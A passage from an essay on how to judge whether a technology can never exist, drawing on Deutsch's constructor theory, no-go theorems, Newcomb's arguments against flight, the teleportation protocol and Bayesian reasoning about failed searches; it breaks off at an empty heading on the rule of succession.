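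Darwin does not mention anyone who has tried to fly a balloon made of Roman cloth, but we can check the idea with a rough calculation. Air at 100°C weighs about 0.28 kilograms per cubic metre less than air at 15°C, so a round balloon 16 metres across would lift about 600 kilograms. If the canvas weighed half a kilogram per square metre, the balloon would weigh about 400 kilograms, leaving 200 for a passenger, a basket and the ropes. If the canvas weighed twice as much, a balloon of that size would not leave the ground, and the Romans would have needed one about 24 metres across to carry the same load. The calculation assumes that the cloth holds hot air well. The Montgolfiers lined their balloon with paper, but the Romans had no paper and would have needed another way to seal the cloth. Darwin's claim is plausible, but nobody can be sure without building such a balloon.

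The same arithmetic suggests why a curious Roman might have given up. Lift depends on the balloon's volume, while the weight of the cloth depends on its surface area, so small balloons need much lighter cloth. A model two metres across would rise only if its cloth weighed less than about 90 grams per square metre. One made of sailcloth would have stayed on the ground, and its maker could easily have concluded that the idea did not work at any size.

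If Darwin is right, people lived for many centuries without balloons although they had everything they needed to make them except the idea. A Roman who argued that people could not fly because nobody ever had would have been wrong about what Roman workshops could make, as well as about the future. Darwin's lesson for enthusiasts is that a technology can be possible for a very long time without anyone developing it.

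### What the counterexample proves

The computer refutes the rule that a thing can never exist if nobody has built it and nobody can see any progress towards it, since one exception is enough to refute a rule. It does not show that any other absent thing is possible. In 1825 there were no computers and no perpetual motion machines. Their absence did not prove that either was impossible, but perpetual motion machines were impossible anyway.

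A single exception also does not show how often the inference fails. Even if the inference were right in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, critics could still cite the computer, because they already know it was eventually built. To find out how often the inference fails, they would have to examine cases chosen without regard to their outcome.

The example is also weak against people who apply the inference only to things that many others have wanted and seriously tried to make. Nobody was trying to build a general-purpose computer in 1825, so on their view its absence then was not evidence that it was impossible. The critic could choose 1878 instead, after Babbage had spent decades on the problem, but that was mostly the work of one man, who had stopped hoping to build the whole machine. A defender of the inference can accept all the facts about Babbage and still think that a century of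 well-funded failure by many different groups would be some evidence of impossibility.

A sceptic about a proposed machine has a better reply if she can argue that the machine is impossible in principle, since the doubter of 1825 had only the absence of computers to go on. If her argument is sound, the history of computing is irrelevant to it. For example, if the machine would violate the conservation of energy, its inventor cannot answer that objection by pointing out that computers did not exist once either.

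This reply succeeds only by giving up the argument from absence. A law of nature or a theorem that rules out the machine would do so even if nobody had ever tried to build one. The sceptic therefore has to defend the argument in principle on its own, and she can't fill a gap in it by pointing out that the machine doesn't exist yet.

She also has to check that it really is such an argument. A doubter in 1825 could have argued that calculating requires understanding and that brass wheels understand nothing. This would have seemed to rule out every possible machine, however well made. But the section that Clement assembled in 1832 gave correct results to operators who did not understand how it worked, and it understood nothing itself. The doubter's mistake would have been to assume that anything people do by thinking can't be done another way.

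Turing considered a much stronger argument, based on a theorem he had proved himself. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer at all, and no future invention will change that. Some people concluded that machines could never equal the human mind. Turing replied that the theorem proved a limit for machines, but that they had only asserted that people are free of it.

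## The view that only a law of nature or a theorem rules a thing out

Some people think that a thing is impossible only if a law of nature or a theorem rules it out, and that people could overcome any other obstacle if they knew enough. On this view, a sceptic who cannot cite such a law or theorem should not say "never". Deutsch (2012) gave the view a precise form in *Constructor Theory*, proposing that physicists state their theories as accounts of which changes can be caused, which cannot, and why.

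### Deutsch's definition of a possible task

Deutsch applies the word "possible" to tasks rather than machines. A task is a list of starting states, each with the end states that would count as success. Making ammonia, for example, starts with hydrogen and nitrogen and ends with ammonia. A constructor, in his terms, is anything that brings about such a change and can then do it again. The iron catalyst in an ammonia plant is a constructor, and a car factory is nearly one.

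He defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could keep its ability to do so, and as impossible otherwise. Real machines make mistakes and wear out, so if the definition required perfection, every task would be impossible.

The description of a task has to include the energy it uses and the waste it produces, so a wheel powered by mains electricity is not a perpetual motion machine. The description does not include how the constructor works, so a law that forbids the task rules out every design for performing it, as the conservation of energy does with perpetual motion.

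Deutsch then argues that every task is either forbidden or achievable. Suppose that nobody ever manages to perform some task beyond a certain accuracy. There are three possible explanations:

- It simply turned out that way, perhaps because nobody tried.
- People lacked the knowledge or the wealth.
- Something would have stopped them whatever they knew.

If people have failed at a task because of bad luck, ignorance or poverty, the task is still possible, because no law of nature prevented it. If something would have stopped them whatever they knew, a true statement of that fact would express a law of nature, and the task would be impossible. So if no law forbids a task, the right knowledge is enough to perform it. Deutsch treats poverty much like ignorance because he defines wealth as the changes someone could bring about without learning anything new. A Stone Age tribe living above iron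 ore and coal is poor mainly because it does not know how to make steel.

### Objections to the dichotomy

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers whether this view amounts to the tautology that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. The article answers that Deutsch is making a claim about barriers, namely that there are none apart from the laws of physics. But the same worry applies to the inference that an insuperable obstacle must be a law. If "law of nature" means "whatever no knowledge could overcome", the dichotomy is true by definition, and we can't learn anything from it about space elevators. If laws have to be general truths about how nature works, the dichotomy is informative, but an obstacle could then be permanent without being a law. For instance, some task might need conditions that existed only in the early universe.

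Deutsch discusses that example and would include the required pressure or curvature of spacetime in the starting state, so that whether the task is possible never depends on the date. Whether anyone can obtain such a starting state from what nature supplies is a separate question. He calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes finding all the materials, after the pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Deutsch suggests that his theory may eventually settle these cases too, but he has not shown that it does. Until someone shows this, a thing might be possible as a task even though people starting from our conditions could never achieve it.

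Another objection is that something can always be true without being a law, as the example of the emerald and the royal crown shows. Deutsch needs this distinction and says his theory is incompatible with the view that laws only summarize what happens. Defenders of that view can reply that they count a regularity as a law only if it belongs to the simplest and most informative description of the world, which would probably not mention royal crowns.

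A critic can also object that a ban based on today's physics might be mistaken, because nobody has a list of the true laws. Deutsch agrees, since he regards all scientific theories as guesses that people test, including deep principles such as the conservation of energy. In the 1920s, experiments seemed to show that an atomic nucleus lost more energy in one kind of radioactive decay than the decay products carried away. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle carried the rest. Deutsch thinks that if this guess had only rescued the principle, physicists would have given up both the guess and the principle. But the particle soon helped to explain other observations.

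So physicists can have good reasons to believe that a law holds without being certain of it, though this falls short of the standard Hossenfelder set. An inventor who says that energy may not be conserved has not given anyone a reason to expect his machine to work. Deutsch classes such remarks as research proposals because they don't explain anything.

The fallibility of laws is also a problem for enthusiasts. If no law forbids a thing, it is possible in Deutsch's sense, but the absence of a known law against it does not show this. Deutsch says that existing physics can rule a task out, but cannot show that one is possible until someone has designed a constructor for it. Anyone who calls a task possible before then must be relying on a further principle. Deutsch proposes that a suitably connected network of possible tasks is always a possible task, but he admits this may be only approximately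 true.

Finally, many things that are possible in this sense, such as the collider the size of the Milky Way, are things nobody will ever have the resources to make. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that science is already running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. Deutsch can answer that he was defining a word, not making a forecast, and that people who care about a particular resource can include it in the task. He gives the example of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a mass *M* of gold with energy *E*. Relativity makes this impossible in principle if *E* is less than (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light, but with more energy it may be possible. If the gold is to have one kilogram more mass than the hydrogen, *E* must be at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 25 billion kilowatt-hours.

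This works for energy, but no law fixes how much money people will spend or how long they will keep trying. An investor therefore cannot use Deutsch's definition to determine whether anyone will ever build a thing, though she can use it to identify what a person who calls the thing impossible in principle has to prove.

### What an argument in principle has to establish

Deutsch mentions earlier disputes about aeroplanes and nuclear power, and later ones about controlled fusion and quantum computers. He thinks that people in such disputes have relied on intuition more than on fundamental theory, and that a valid argument for impossibility has to rest on a law of nature in the end. Anyone who offers one has to show that:

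- the law or theorem holds, and so do its assumptions;
- the thing, as its would-be builders define it, would violate the law or theorem;
- the argument covers every way of making the thing, including ways that nobody has imagined yet.

Physicists call a theorem that seems to block some goal a no-go theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it as a formal argument that certain physical assumptions cannot all be true together with a theory's predictions, so that people have to give up at least one assumption, though the theorem does not show which. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) adds that nobody should accept the conclusion if an assumption is wrong or badly defined. Such theorems have stopped whole research programmes, as Dardashti (2021) observes in *No-Go Theorems*, so a bad assumption can halt a lot of research. *Haag as a How-To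 Theorem* (2023) argues that a no-go theorem also gives practical guidance, since people can look for an assumption they could do without and so reach the goal another way.

The hardest part of proving a thing impossible is showing that the argument covers every way of making it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that one workable design proves a thing feasible, while a proof of impossibility has to exclude all designs, and people may not have thought of most of them. Forecasters face a similar problem even when they claim much less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of the steps they considered necessary for cheap AI that can do nearly all valuable work. They agreed that such AI is possible and argued only about the date. Another route could make one of their steps unnecessary,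 so they considered whether they had neglected any parallel paths, and answered that they had kept the steps general except for assuming that the AI would run on transistors, which they defended at length.

A proof can rule out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of, which examining known designs cannot do. Freitas and Merkle cite the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that runs forever if the first predicts that it will stop, and stops if the first predicts that it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist. A conservation law is just as general, but most arguments against particular technologies are not.

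### Newcomb on flying machines

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against flying machines in two essays. He published one in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. Today in Science History dates the other to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers first flew, and he reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. His main argument went roughly as follows:

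1. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it becomes eight times as heavy, but its wings have only four times the area.
2. The air supports wings in proportion to their area.
3. So a larger copy of the same machine can carry less for its weight, and at some size it will not even lift itself.
4. The builder could save weight by making the parts thinner, but they would then be too weak.
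5. So a machine large enough to carry a man needs a far stronger material or an entirely new kind of force.

Newcomb concluded in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but the second premise leaves out speed. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed through the air, so a copy with every dimension doubled can lift its weight, which is eight times as great, by flying about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew that speed mattered but forgot it when he considered the larger machine. In the same 1903 essay he wrote that a slightly tilted surface ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man.

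Newcomb could have made a better argument about engines. A copy of a flying machine with every dimension doubled would be eight times as heavy and would have to fly faster, so it would need about eleven times the power. He reckoned that an engine enlarged in the same way would give less than eight times the power. Beyond some size, then, copies of a given machine could not fly. But that size depends on the engine and the materials, and he did not work it out.

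Builders also didn't have to make an aeroplane by enlarging a toy. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could avoid the problem by changing the design. Newcomb conceded that this was "quite true", but insisted that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". An argument about scaled copies cannot prove what he claimed to have shown by the end of the essay, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

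In 1901 Newcomb had wished for a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The Wrights' wings had about an eighth of that area and were made of cloth stretched over wooden frames. Struts and wires supplied the stiffness Newcomb expected from the metal. The machine weighed about 275 kilograms without its pilot and flew at roughly 30 miles an hour. Newcomb had also asked how a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second could stop, but a pilot at 30 miles an hour could land on skids.

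Newcomb claimed that flight was impossible in his own time, not that it was impossible in principle. He thought that people might discover forces in the twentieth century that would carry them between continents faster than any bird. Even his limited claim was false, because the Wrights flew using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which were already available when he wrote.

He also relied on the argument from absence. He compared flight to squaring the circle, and wrote that people had almost never solved a problem their predecessors had tried and failed to solve, unless they had discovered something those predecessors had never conceived of. He anticipated the parallel-case argument too, writing that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He was right about that, but his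 calculation was still flawed.

### Teleportation

The physicist Michio Kaku explains in *Prospect* why teleportation used to seem impossible. A machine that sends an object elsewhere would apparently have to measure the exact state of every atom in the object. But under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, nobody can measure both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly.

The uncertainty principle holds, so the weak point is the assumption that the machine has to measure the state in order to send it. In 1993 Charles Bennett and five colleagues published a protocol that does not need to. Suppose that Alice has a particle in the state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two states that a measurement can tell apart, and the numbers *a* and *b* determine how likely each result is. If Alice measures the particle, she gets 0 or 1 and destroys the original state, so she can't find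 out *a* and *b*. She can still send the state to Bob:

1. Alice and Bob each take one particle of an entangled pair, that is, two particles that have a joint state although neither has a definite state of its own.
2. Alice makes a joint measurement on the original particle and her half of the pair. It shows how the two are related, not what state either of them was in. There are four possible results, and each has a probability of one quarter whatever *a* and *b* are, so Alice learns nothing about them.
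3. Bob's particle is now in the state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, *a*|0⟩ − *b*|1⟩, *a*|1⟩ + *b*|0⟩ or *a*|1⟩ − *b*|0⟩, depending on Alice's result.
4. Alice sends Bob her result in an ordinary message of two bits. He then leaves his particle alone, reverses the minus sign, swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, or does both, and his particle ends up in the original state.

The protocol does not violate the no-cloning theorem, which forbids any machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Alice's measurement destroys the state of her particle, so at most one particle is ever in the state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. The protocol does not violate relativity either, because the message cannot travel faster than light.

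Physicists have since teleported the states of photons and of beryllium and caesium atoms, and when Kaku wrote, a group in Vienna held the distance record with 600 metres across the Danube. Whether teleportation is possible also depends on what people mean by it. The no-cloning theorem still rules out a machine that produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original untouched. Kaku knows of no law against teleporting a whole person, but thinks developing the technology might take centuries or millennia.

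Kaku made a similar mistake. He used to tell his students that invisibility was impossible because light could not bend around an object as required without travelling faster than light. He relied on Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it enters a material such as glass, and assumed that the material was uniform. In 2006, physicists at Duke University and Imperial College hid an object from microwaves by surrounding it with rings whose structure varied from place to place.

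### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's criticism

People can also misjudge whether a theory is possible. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. Some physicists hoped to add hidden variables, further properties of particles that would determine every result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics, and many physicists considered the question settled.

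In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two quantities always equals the sum of their averages. Von Neumann's proof depends on the assumption that this also holds in a hypothetical state in which hidden variables fix every result. In that state each quantity has only one value, which is also its average, so the value of the sum would have to equal the sum of the values.

No assignment of fixed values satisfies von Neumann's assumption for the spin of an electron. In suitable units, a measurement along one direction gives +1 or −1, and so does a measurement along a direction at right angles to it. The sum of the two quantities corresponds to a measurement along the diagonal between them, which gives +√2 or −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can add up only to 2, 0 or −2.

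The physicist John Bell accepted the mathematics but rejected the assumption that the values in a single electron must add up. An experimenter measures the sum by turning the magnet to a third direction, not by measuring both spins and adding the results. This is a different experiment, so the three values in a single electron need not add up, although the averages must. Suppose someone prepares many electrons so that the diagonal measurement always gives +√2, or about 1.41. A measurement along either of the other two directions then gives +1 about 85 per cent of the time, for an average of about 0.71. The two averages add up to about 1.41, as they should, even though the fixed values in each electron could only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

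Bell had another reason to suspect von Neumann's proof. In 1952 David Bohm had published a hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. If the proof had excluded all such theories, Bohm's would have been impossible. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) notes that Bell began the paper containing his own famous theorem by discussing why the earlier proofs fell short.

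Bell's theorem shows only that hidden variables cannot reproduce the quantum predictions if they are local, meaning that a measurement in one place cannot influence the result of another far away. Bohm's theory is not local, so the theorem does not rule it out. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) argues that Bell's result and others like it are not no-go theorems by themselves, and that some no longer apply when the question is which devices people can build to imitate quantum statistics. For example, two ordinary computers could produce the same statistics if they exchanged messages before answering. The theorem applies only if the task forbids them to communicate.

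### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build many kinds of product, with every atom in its intended place, by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions. Some versions would also build copies of themselves. In 2001 Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". The fullest reply considered here is by Freitas and Merkle, who were not neutral, since they had worked on assemblers for years and Freitas filed a patent in 2004 on a method of building diamond by positioning molecules.

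Living cells are full of molecular machines, so critics before Smalley were wrong to argue that heat or quantum effects would make any such machine too unreliable to work. Smalley's objections were more specific. In his "fat fingers" objection, he observed that an ordinary chemical reaction involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. He thought the assembler would need a finger for each atom to control the reaction completely. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit.

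Freitas and Merkle deny that an assembler needs so many fingers. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose extremely fine tip can move single molecules. If atoms and small molecules proved too hard to handle, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and the assembler could join those.

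Smalley also had a "sticky fingers" objection, that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off in the right place. Freitas and Merkle answer that this might spoil some reactions but not all. They point out that neither of Smalley's objections applies to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that the cell's genetic instructions specify.

The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can build precise structures to order, but it is weaker evidence that the assembler Drexler had in mind is possible. The ribosome works in water, joins about twenty kinds of ready-made unit and always uses the same type of reaction, so it does not show that a machine could build diamond, let alone almost anything. The wider the range of products an assembler must be able to make, the less the ribosome supports its possibility.

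Smalley therefore did not rule out every design, but Freitas and Merkle went too far in the other direction when they concluded that people will eventually build assemblers. They had theoretical studies and a few laboratory reactions, but no complete design that anyone had shown to work. They also suggested that the first assembler would appear between 2015 and 2019. The first automatic self-copying device had come in 2002, 45 years after the first hand-operated one, so they added 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when researchers had put together a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas. They warned that funding would affect the schedule more than technical difficulty would.

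Those years have passed, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The forecast was wrong, which is not surprising, since it extrapolated from a single interval between two quite different machines. Its failure does not strengthen Smalley's objections. Neither side has settled the question by producing a law that forbids assemblers or a design that works.

### The rocket belt

A rocket belt is a small rocket that a pilot wears to fly. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares it with the Wrights' aeroplane and notes that each could at first carry one person a few hundred metres. Engineers could improve the aeroplane for decades with better materials and larger engines. The rocket belt could fly for 21 seconds in 1960, and for about 30 seconds after nearly sixty years of work.

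The difficulty is that the belt has to lift its own fuel. A rocket hovers by throwing propellant downwards, and the heavier it is, the more it has to throw each second. The early belts used hydrogen peroxide, and burned roughly 1/120 of their current total weight each second. If the pilot and the empty belt together weigh 110 kilograms, the fuel needed to hover for *t* seconds is 110 × (e^(*t*/120) − 1) kilograms, where e is about 2.718.

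| Time in the air | Fuel needed |
|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 21 kg |
| 1 minute | 71 kg |
| 5 minutes | 1,230 kg |
| 10 minutes | 16,200 kg |

These figures are too low for the longer flights, because they leave out the weight of larger tanks and a more powerful motor. A propellant twice as good would double the flight time for the same weight of fuel. But a ten-minute flight would still need more than a ton of fuel, which is more than any pilot could wear.

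This is a design-specific limit. It follows from the conservation of momentum and applies to any rocket that carries all its propellant, however well built. Evans concludes that longer flights would need a new kind of technology. The calculation would not have justified the claim in 1960 that people could never fly for several minutes with an engine on their backs. A jet engine takes in air and throws it downwards, so it has to carry only its fuel, and pilots wearing small jet engines have since flown for several minutes.

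## The view that absence is evidence by degrees

People often have to decide whether to keep looking for something when no known law forbids it and no known design works. Those who hold the fourth view think past failures can help them decide. They treat a thing's absence as evidence that it is impossible, and they consider that evidence stronger the more likely it is that somebody would have made the thing by now if it were possible.

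### Calculating the strength of the evidence

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once someone has learned the evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before we consider the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true.

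Let H be the claim that a thing can never exist, and let E be the failure of every effort so far to make it. The calculation needs the prior weight on impossibility, *q*, and the search coverage, *c*. The prior weight is the probability someone gives to H before counting the failures.

If the thing is impossible, the efforts were certain to fail, so P(E | H) is 1. If it is possible, they had a probability of 1 − *c* of failing. The overall probability of failure was therefore *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*), and the weight on impossibility after the failures is:

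*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*))

Imagine 100 proposed machines, of which 20 are impossible, so that *q* is 0.2. Inventors work on all of them, with a coverage of 0.5. They will build about 40 of the 80 possible machines. That leaves 60 that nobody has built, and 20 of those, or a third, are impossible. Other levels of coverage give these results:

| Search coverage | Weight on impossibility after failure, starting from 0.20 |
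|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |

Before anyone has tried to make a thing, coverage is close to zero, and the thing's absence is almost no evidence that it can never exist. This was true of the general-purpose computer in 1825. Perpetual motion machines, which many people have tried and failed to build, belong near the bottom of the table.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because failure multiplies the odds of impossibility by 1/(1 − *c*). A coverage of 0.9 multiplies them by ten, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4. People who agree about every failed attempt can still disagree about whether the thing is possible if they started with different probabilities of impossibility. With a coverage of 0.9, someone who began at 1 per cent should end at 9 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent should end at 91 per cent.

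Counting the attempts is a poor way to estimate coverage. If ten teams each have a 20 per cent chance of success and their chances are independent, their combined coverage is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If all ten use the same method, which will work either for all of them or for none, their combined coverage is still 20 per cent.

The result also depends on what "impossible" means. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a machine is impossible in principle, a 40 per cent chance that it is possible only with materials or knowledge that nobody has yet, and a 40 per cent chance that it is possible with present means. Engineers then search the present means thoroughly enough that, if those means were sufficient, they would have a 90 per cent chance of success. If they fail, the probability that the machine is impossible at present rises from 60 to 94 per cent, but the probability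 that it is impossible in principle rises only from 20 to 31 per cent. Most of the probability is now on "not yet", because even a perfect search of today's methods provides little evidence about methods that don't exist. It would be a mistake to report the 94 per cent as the probability of "never", and the alchemists' critics could have made the same mistake if they had concluded from the alchemists' failures that making gold was impossible in principle.

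### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

According to a popular slogan, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this slogan in 2009 using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable given the first than given the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it favours the first.

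His main example is a missing fossil. Two living species may have a common ancestor, and finding a fossil intermediate in form between them would be evidence that they do. Looking for one and not finding it must therefore favour separate ancestry, at least slightly. So the slogan is false if taken literally, but the evidence may be so weak that ignoring it does no harm.

Suppose a geologist has a 1 per cent chance of finding an intermediate fossil during her career if two species have a common ancestor, and a 0.01 per cent chance if they don't. Finding one favours common ancestry by 100 to 1, which is strong evidence. Finding none favours separate ancestry by 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If she never looked, she was certain to find nothing under either hypothesis, so the lack of a fossil favours neither.

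For a machine that nobody has built, failure multiplies the odds of impossibility by the corresponding ratio, 1/(1 − *c*). This quantifies Adler's condition that certain effects should have appeared by now. It also shows why sceptics can correctly say that a failed search is evidence while enthusiasts correctly reply that a poor search is very weak evidence.

Geologists know something about how often fossils form and survive, but nobody has measured how often a possible machine gets built, so its coverage is only somebody's judgement. A rough judgement is often enough. If *q* is 0.2 and coverage lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the weight on impossibility rises to between 26 and 38 per cent. That is too low to justify saying "never", but the failures still count as evidence. Someone who can't choose between two estimates of coverage can use their average in the formula, weighted by how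 likely she thinks each is.

Estimates of coverage need to be more precise when coverage is high, because small differences then have large effects. Coverage of 0.9 multiplies the odds that the machine is impossible by ten, while coverage of 0.99 multiplies them by a hundred. To justify the higher figure, a sceptic has to claim that the search would have missed a possible machine only one time in a hundred, which is hard to do when the machine might depend on methods nobody has thought of.

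### The letter in the desk

Failure can make a search less likely to succeed overall while making the next attempt more likely to succeed. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, illustrated this with a missing letter. An assistant puts 80 per cent of letters in a desk with eight drawers and leaves the rest elsewhere. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. The owner searches the drawers thoroughly, one at a time, without finding the letter.

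Let *L*₀ be the initial probability that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers and *i* the number already found empty. The probability that the letter is in the desk at all is then

*L*ᵢ = *L*₀(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*₀)

and the probability that it is in the next drawer is

*S*ᵢ = *L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀)

Each drawer starts with a probability of *L*₀/*n*. Finding a drawer empty reduces its probability to zero and raises the probability of every other place where the letter might be, inside or outside the desk, by the same factor.

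| Drawers found empty | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The middle column also follows from the coverage formula. The prior probability of "not in the desk" is 0.2 and the coverage after *i* drawers is *i*/8, so the probability rises to one third after four drawers.

An inventor who has ruled out most of the known methods may therefore be right that her next attempt is more likely to succeed than her first was, and a sceptic may also be right that the project as a whole now looks less likely to succeed than when she began. They contradict each other only if one of them thinks the two probabilities must rise or fall together.

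The rise in the right-hand column depends on conditions that inventors seldom have. They have no complete list of designs to try, and they usually try the most promising ones first. If the first drawer had held 40 per cent of the probability and the other seven had shared another 40 per cent, finding the first one empty would leave less than a 10 per cent chance that the letter was in the second. Searches are also imperfect, since an inventor may run out of money halfway through developing a sound design. If the desk's owner noticed the letter only half the time when he looked in the right drawer, he could search all eight drawers without finding it, and there would still be a two-thirds chance that it was in the desk.

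Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. With each failed search, both the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that her next search will find it fall. After seven searches, the chance that it is in the desk is still about 61 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a methodical searcher, because she has probably opened some drawers more than once. The chance that her next search will find it has fallen from 10 per cent to less than 8 per cent. The same reasoning applies to inventors who keep rediscovering the same design.

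If the searcher is certain about the desk from the start, no failure can change her mind. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As the busts are smashed, he grows more confident in the next one, until he is sure of the last. His reasoning is correct if *L*₀ equals 1. If he had been less certain at the start, each empty bust should also have made him more doubtful that any of them contained a pearl.

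Falk and colleagues tested whether people reason correctly about such searches by giving problems to 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about a bus that might have stopped running for the night. The two questions also differed in scope (the whole search or the next step) and in the answer they required (numbers or only the direction of change).

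No student gave a correct set of numbers. Thirty-five realised that the overall chance of success falls and 27 that the chance of success at the next step rises, but only 12 realised both. In two thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the probabilities stays constant. Some kept the probability for the whole desk at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10 per cent and subtracted that for each empty one, so the probability for the desk fell too far, to 70, 40 and then 10 per cent.

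One student wrote that "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues suggest that many students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a measure of what they knew. Some had also learned in statistics classes that past tosses of a coin don't affect the next one, and wrongly applied this to the letter.

Students did better when the problem was described differently. In the new version, the letter was certainly in a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so students could see the 20 per cent. Of 54 students, 18 gave the right numbers. In a second group of 109, who answered both questions about the desk, 48 were right about the unlocked drawers as a whole and 73 about the next drawer. No student in either group then solved the bus problem, although it has the same structure.

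Both of the students' errors would also matter in reasoning about technology. Someone who keeps the probability of a machine constant learns nothing from repeated failures, while someone who subtracts a fixed amount for each failure becomes too pessimistic too quickly. In practice, nobody knows how many locked drawers there are, so the prior probability that the machine is impossible is a guess at their share of the total.

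### A search that never has to end

The rising chance of success at the next step affects how long people should keep looking. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) starts with the history of malaria. Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, but nobody knew how it spread until Ronald Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes carry it. Testing soil was easy, while dissecting insects took much more work. A sensible researcher would start with the easy tests and try the harder ones only if the easy ones failed.

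In the model, a researcher faces a continuous range of projects. The innovation is feasible with probability *p*. If it is feasible, exactly one project leads to it, and each project is equally likely to be the one. The projects become steadily more expensive, without limit. In each period she chooses how many to examine, and she values a later success less than an earlier one.

Benkert and Letina prove that she should either never start or continue until she succeeds. Suppose she planned to stop after some period. In that period she would examine every project worth its cost, up to one that only just broke even. If they all failed, the projects just beyond that point would each be a little more likely to succeed than before, just as the next drawer is, so some of them would now be worth examining. The same would happen after every planned stop. Since the innovation is infeasible with probability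 1 − *p*, she may search forever.

Her confidence that the innovation is feasible falls throughout. Benkert and Letina's formula for this confidence is the coverage formula with different symbols, where coverage is the share of projects already examined. She examines fewer projects in each period, and her effort shrinks towards zero, so she does not go bankrupt.

The model also implies that she never examines the most expensive projects. Suppose that *p* is 0.8, that the projects run from *j* = 0 to *j* = 1, and that the cost per unit of the range is a tenth of the prize divided by 1 − *j*. Her coverage would then rise towards a limit of about 97 per cent, and her weight on impossibility would approach 90 per cent. Even after an endless search, a perfectly rational researcher would be left with a one in ten chance that the thing was possible but too expensive for her to find.

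This makes it risky to judge whether a thing is possible by whether people are still trying. Benkert and Letina warn funders that a researcher who refuses to give up may be responding correctly to her failures. But her persistence doesn't show an outsider that she is optimistic, because in the model she persists at any level of confidence above zero.

The result holds only if she can reduce her effort as far as she likes. If she had to pay a fixed rent for a laboratory, the gain from another period would eventually be smaller than the rent, and she would close it. She would also stop if she had only one method and did not know whether it worked, the usual assumption in what economists call bandit models. Every failure would then lower her hopes for the next attempt as well as for the whole project.

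### The rule of succession

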